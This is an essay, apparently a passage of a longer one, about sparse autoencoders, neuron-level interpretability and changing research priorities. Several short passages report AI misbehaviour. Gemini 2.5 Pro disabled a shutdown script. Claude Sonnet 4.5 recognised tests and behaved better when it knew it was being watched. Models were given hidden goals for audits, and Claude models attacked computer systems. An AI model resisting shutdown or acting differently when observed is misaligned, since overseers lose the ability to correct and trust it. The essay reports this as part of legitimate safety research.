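|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing what the model says about a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

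One of the three baselines was only partly random. Its directions could move during training as long as their similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. Such a direction can equal 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the random start and u is any direction at right angles to it, so it can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept unrelated to r. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, which means this baseline had room to learn a great deal. It also came closest to the trained SAEs on reconstruction and interpretability. The comparison is a good reason to distrust the usual scores, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs are no better than chance.

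### Finding what nobody was looking for

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) attributes SAEs' mixed record to differences in how much researchers know at the start. He says a probe or a steering vector works better for researchers who already have a concept in mind, while those who don't know what is happening inside a model and need ideas will find SAEs "actually pretty great".

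The clearest examples come from audits. In one exercise, researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. SAEs helped them, but searching the training data by meaning also worked well. That data included some suspicious documents, which an investigator of a real model might not have.

SAEs also revealed that models have features for whether they know facts about a person or thing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* counts this as good evidence for SAEs because the search that found the features didn't refer to the model saying that it doesn't know. Circuit tracing with transcoders, which share many of the strengths and weaknesses of SAEs, showed a model planning ahead without writing the plan down. In an exception to Nanda's rule, SAEs seem to make better classifiers for personal information than the usual methods, although they do worse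 when all the data are in English.

The best example of a practical benefit used no SAE features. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers computed a steering vector from the difference between prompts about being tested and ordinary prompts. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector might also have carried some misalignment, but Nanda's team considers this unlikely. SAEs did not beat the simple vector, even though researchers had hoped dictionaries would supply cleaner directions.

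Interpretability research therefore achieved something valuable here that testing from the outside had failed to do, using a method that needed no dictionary. This supports work on interpretability, but not the share of that work that went into SAEs.

### The same tools made testing cheap

The tools that let newcomers start SAE projects also helped critics to test SAEs.

| Test | Where its SAEs came from |
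|---|---|
| Steering and detecting concepts (AxBench) | Gemma Scope |
| Probing under difficult conditions (Kantamneni and colleagues) | Mainly Gemma Scope |
| Recognising harmful requests (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) | Gemma Scope, plus versions with further training |
| Models with random weights (Heap and colleagues) | Trained for the study |
| Artificial features and partly random SAEs (Korznikov and colleagues) | Trained for the study with an open library |

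The three tests that relied on Gemma Scope appeared within about eight months of its release. Google DeepMind's researchers would have had SAEs anyway, so the release mattered most for outsiders such as Wu and colleagues at Stanford. Without it, they would have had to train good SAEs themselves before testing the method, and readers could have blamed the poor results on how they had trained the SAEs.

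Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 to train each SAE. Training three designs at five levels of sparsity, each in one fully trained version and three partly random ones, takes 60 runs, or about 30 days on one GPU. At $2 an hour, that costs about $1,440 for a single layer of one model. A small university group can afford this, but it is still much more work than downloading SAEs that are already trained.

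The simplest account of crowding leaves out the benefit of quick refutation. If a convenient topic attracts too many researchers but also lets them find its weaknesses sooner, the excess may not last long. A topic with slow experiments could have a smaller excess that lasts for many years.

Sharing a dictionary has a drawback for critics too, because their results are not independent. A fault in how Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope could have affected all three tests, and the improvement from training on conversations shows that such faults can matter. AxBench was also vulnerable to poor feature labels. Three disappointing results from one dictionary are weaker evidence about SAEs in general than three from separate dictionaries would be.

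### Was it a bad bet?

Working on SAEs in 2023 or 2024 may have been a reasonable choice, even though tests in 2025 were disappointing. Suppose that in early 2024 a researcher gives SAEs a 30% chance of transforming interpretability. A year's work on them is worth 10 if they succeed and nothing if they don't, while a year on a safer project is worth 1. The SAE work is worth 3 on average, which makes it the better choice.

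Next suppose that a test of SAEs on a practical task fails 80% of the time if they are not transformative, and 50% of the time even if they are, because researchers don't yet know which tasks suit them. One failure lowers the chance that SAEs are transformative from 30% to 21%, and the researcher should still stay. After four independent failures the chance is 6%, the work is worth 0.6, and the researcher should leave. Both decisions are right given the evidence available at the time. But if three of the four tests would have failed together because they shared a dictionary, the four count as two. The chance is then 14%, and staying is still slightly better.

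These numbers are invented, but Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned similarly. They changed course because several negative results pointed the same way, though they did not consider any single one strong evidence.

As with Kitcher's chemists, a reasonable bet can still attract too many people. The 30% chance might justify several strong teams but not a fiftieth researcher.

Researchers can also be slow to test whether a method is useful, and Nanda's team criticises itself for this. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and for the first half of the year it mostly tried to improve the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features. This work gave quick feedback, and a researcher could improve the score every week, but Nanda says it taught the team little about whether SAEs were useful. Linear probes had existed for years, so the team could have compared SAEs with them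 earlier.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned at the time that replacing a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Researchers often missed this because the usual error scale makes the damage look small. A rise in prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because error gets harder to reduce as it falls. Nanda replied that nobody knew how to evaluate SAE quality, but guessed that SAEs could be useful tools anyway, and they did prove useful for discovery.

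One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called the outcome "entirely foreseeable", and says they left mechanistic interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems because they doubted it. This long-standing scepticism deserves some credit, but the SAE results only partly support it, because it applied to mechanistic interpretability as a whole and parts of the field have since proved useful.

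### Back to individual neurons

SAEs became popular partly because a model's own neurons seemed impossible to interpret, and the evidence at the time made it reasonable to look for better units. In 2023, when Anthropic's researchers rated the interpretability of a small model's neurons from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0. The same year, an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

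In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that the field misread the evidence. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who started the OpenAI project, estimates that about 90% of *neuron poles* in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job for each pole.

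Cammarata explains many of a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs as having grown from an original one. For example, a neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job.

Other researchers reached related conclusions with different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had found in January that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features, and they traced circuits using neurons alone. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of only at what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is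 active for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the word "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Neurons also seem to have practical uses. In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, a task on which SAEs had done well. They also used neurons to study methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

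Cammarata's essay had a mixed reception. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. That can be true even if most neurons are readable, since someone could know what each part does without knowing how billions of them work together.

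*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published in November, provided measurements to support the essay. The team studied a model that sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of neurons, a second model also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to tell apart.

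Eighteen days later, a little-known group replied in its first post on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). The group measured 23 open models using the same 2.9% limit. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Someone trying to explain one prediction of the largest model would therefore have to examine about twenty times as many neurons as for the smallest.

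Bushnaq's warning applies here too, because a 2.9% rise in error may mean a larger loss of ability than it seems to. Neither side has shown that most of a large model's behaviour has a short explanation in terms of neurons.

The exchange is a good example of quick refutation. A little-known group could challenge a company's result within three weeks because the models were free to download and analyzing neurons doesn't require training a dictionary. If neurons turn out to be about as useful as SAE features, the expensive dictionaries will have been unnecessary for some purposes, and interpretability research will cost even less to start.

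### Who moved on and who stayed

Google DeepMind's team announced in March 2025 that it would move from SAE research to other projects, such as comparing models before and after training and studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. It was not giving up on SAEs altogether, and said it would return to them if someone made real progress on their main flaws.

By December the team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering a model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it recommends starting from a safety problem and choosing a *proxy task*, something researchers can measure on today's models that stands in for the real problem. Researchers try the simplest methods first and usually drop a project if it shows no promise after a set period, ideally about two weeks.

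One of the team's examples did not need activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused the model. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

The team also considers whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded, and finds it "pretty hard to tell". But it expects curiosity-driven science to attract more people than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. If so, making experiments slower or less convenient would not remove all the excess.

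Richard Ngo objected to the new approach for reasons similar to those in his reply to Segerie, arguing that important discoveries, such as Newton's and Darwin's, often come from curiosity. Nanda's team accepts that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but thinks the next researcher should probably do something more practical.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change during 2026. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on breaking models down into understandable parts and explaining how those parts interact. It now gives more weight to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of why Claude models attacked real computer systems. Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgent new problems than with failed tests, so this is weak evidence that researchers respond to bad results. Google DeepMind's change is much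 stronger evidence because the team named the results that caused it.

Both teams left a method or a goal but stayed in interpretability, where their skills with activations remained useful. Such a move is easy, so it is weak evidence about whether researchers would leave interpretability if another safety topic needed them more.

SAE research continued after the bad results. Anthropic's update for June 2026 introduces a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE, and new dictionaries for Gemma 3 and Qwen models appeared between December 2025 and May 2026. Some of this persistence is reasonable. While reducing its own effort, Google DeepMind's team encouraged others to study the known flaws and look for fixes. It pointed to Matryoshka SAEs, which had reduced two of those flaws with a small change to training. But a better dictionary still has to outperform a linear probe, and Matryoshka SAEs were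 among the designs that recovered under a tenth of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

Newcomers can also use newer tools. In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version of the Jacobian lens that more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Its developers released the code, the trained lenses and a demonstration on Neuronpedia, so a newcomer can try it as easily as an SAE feature.
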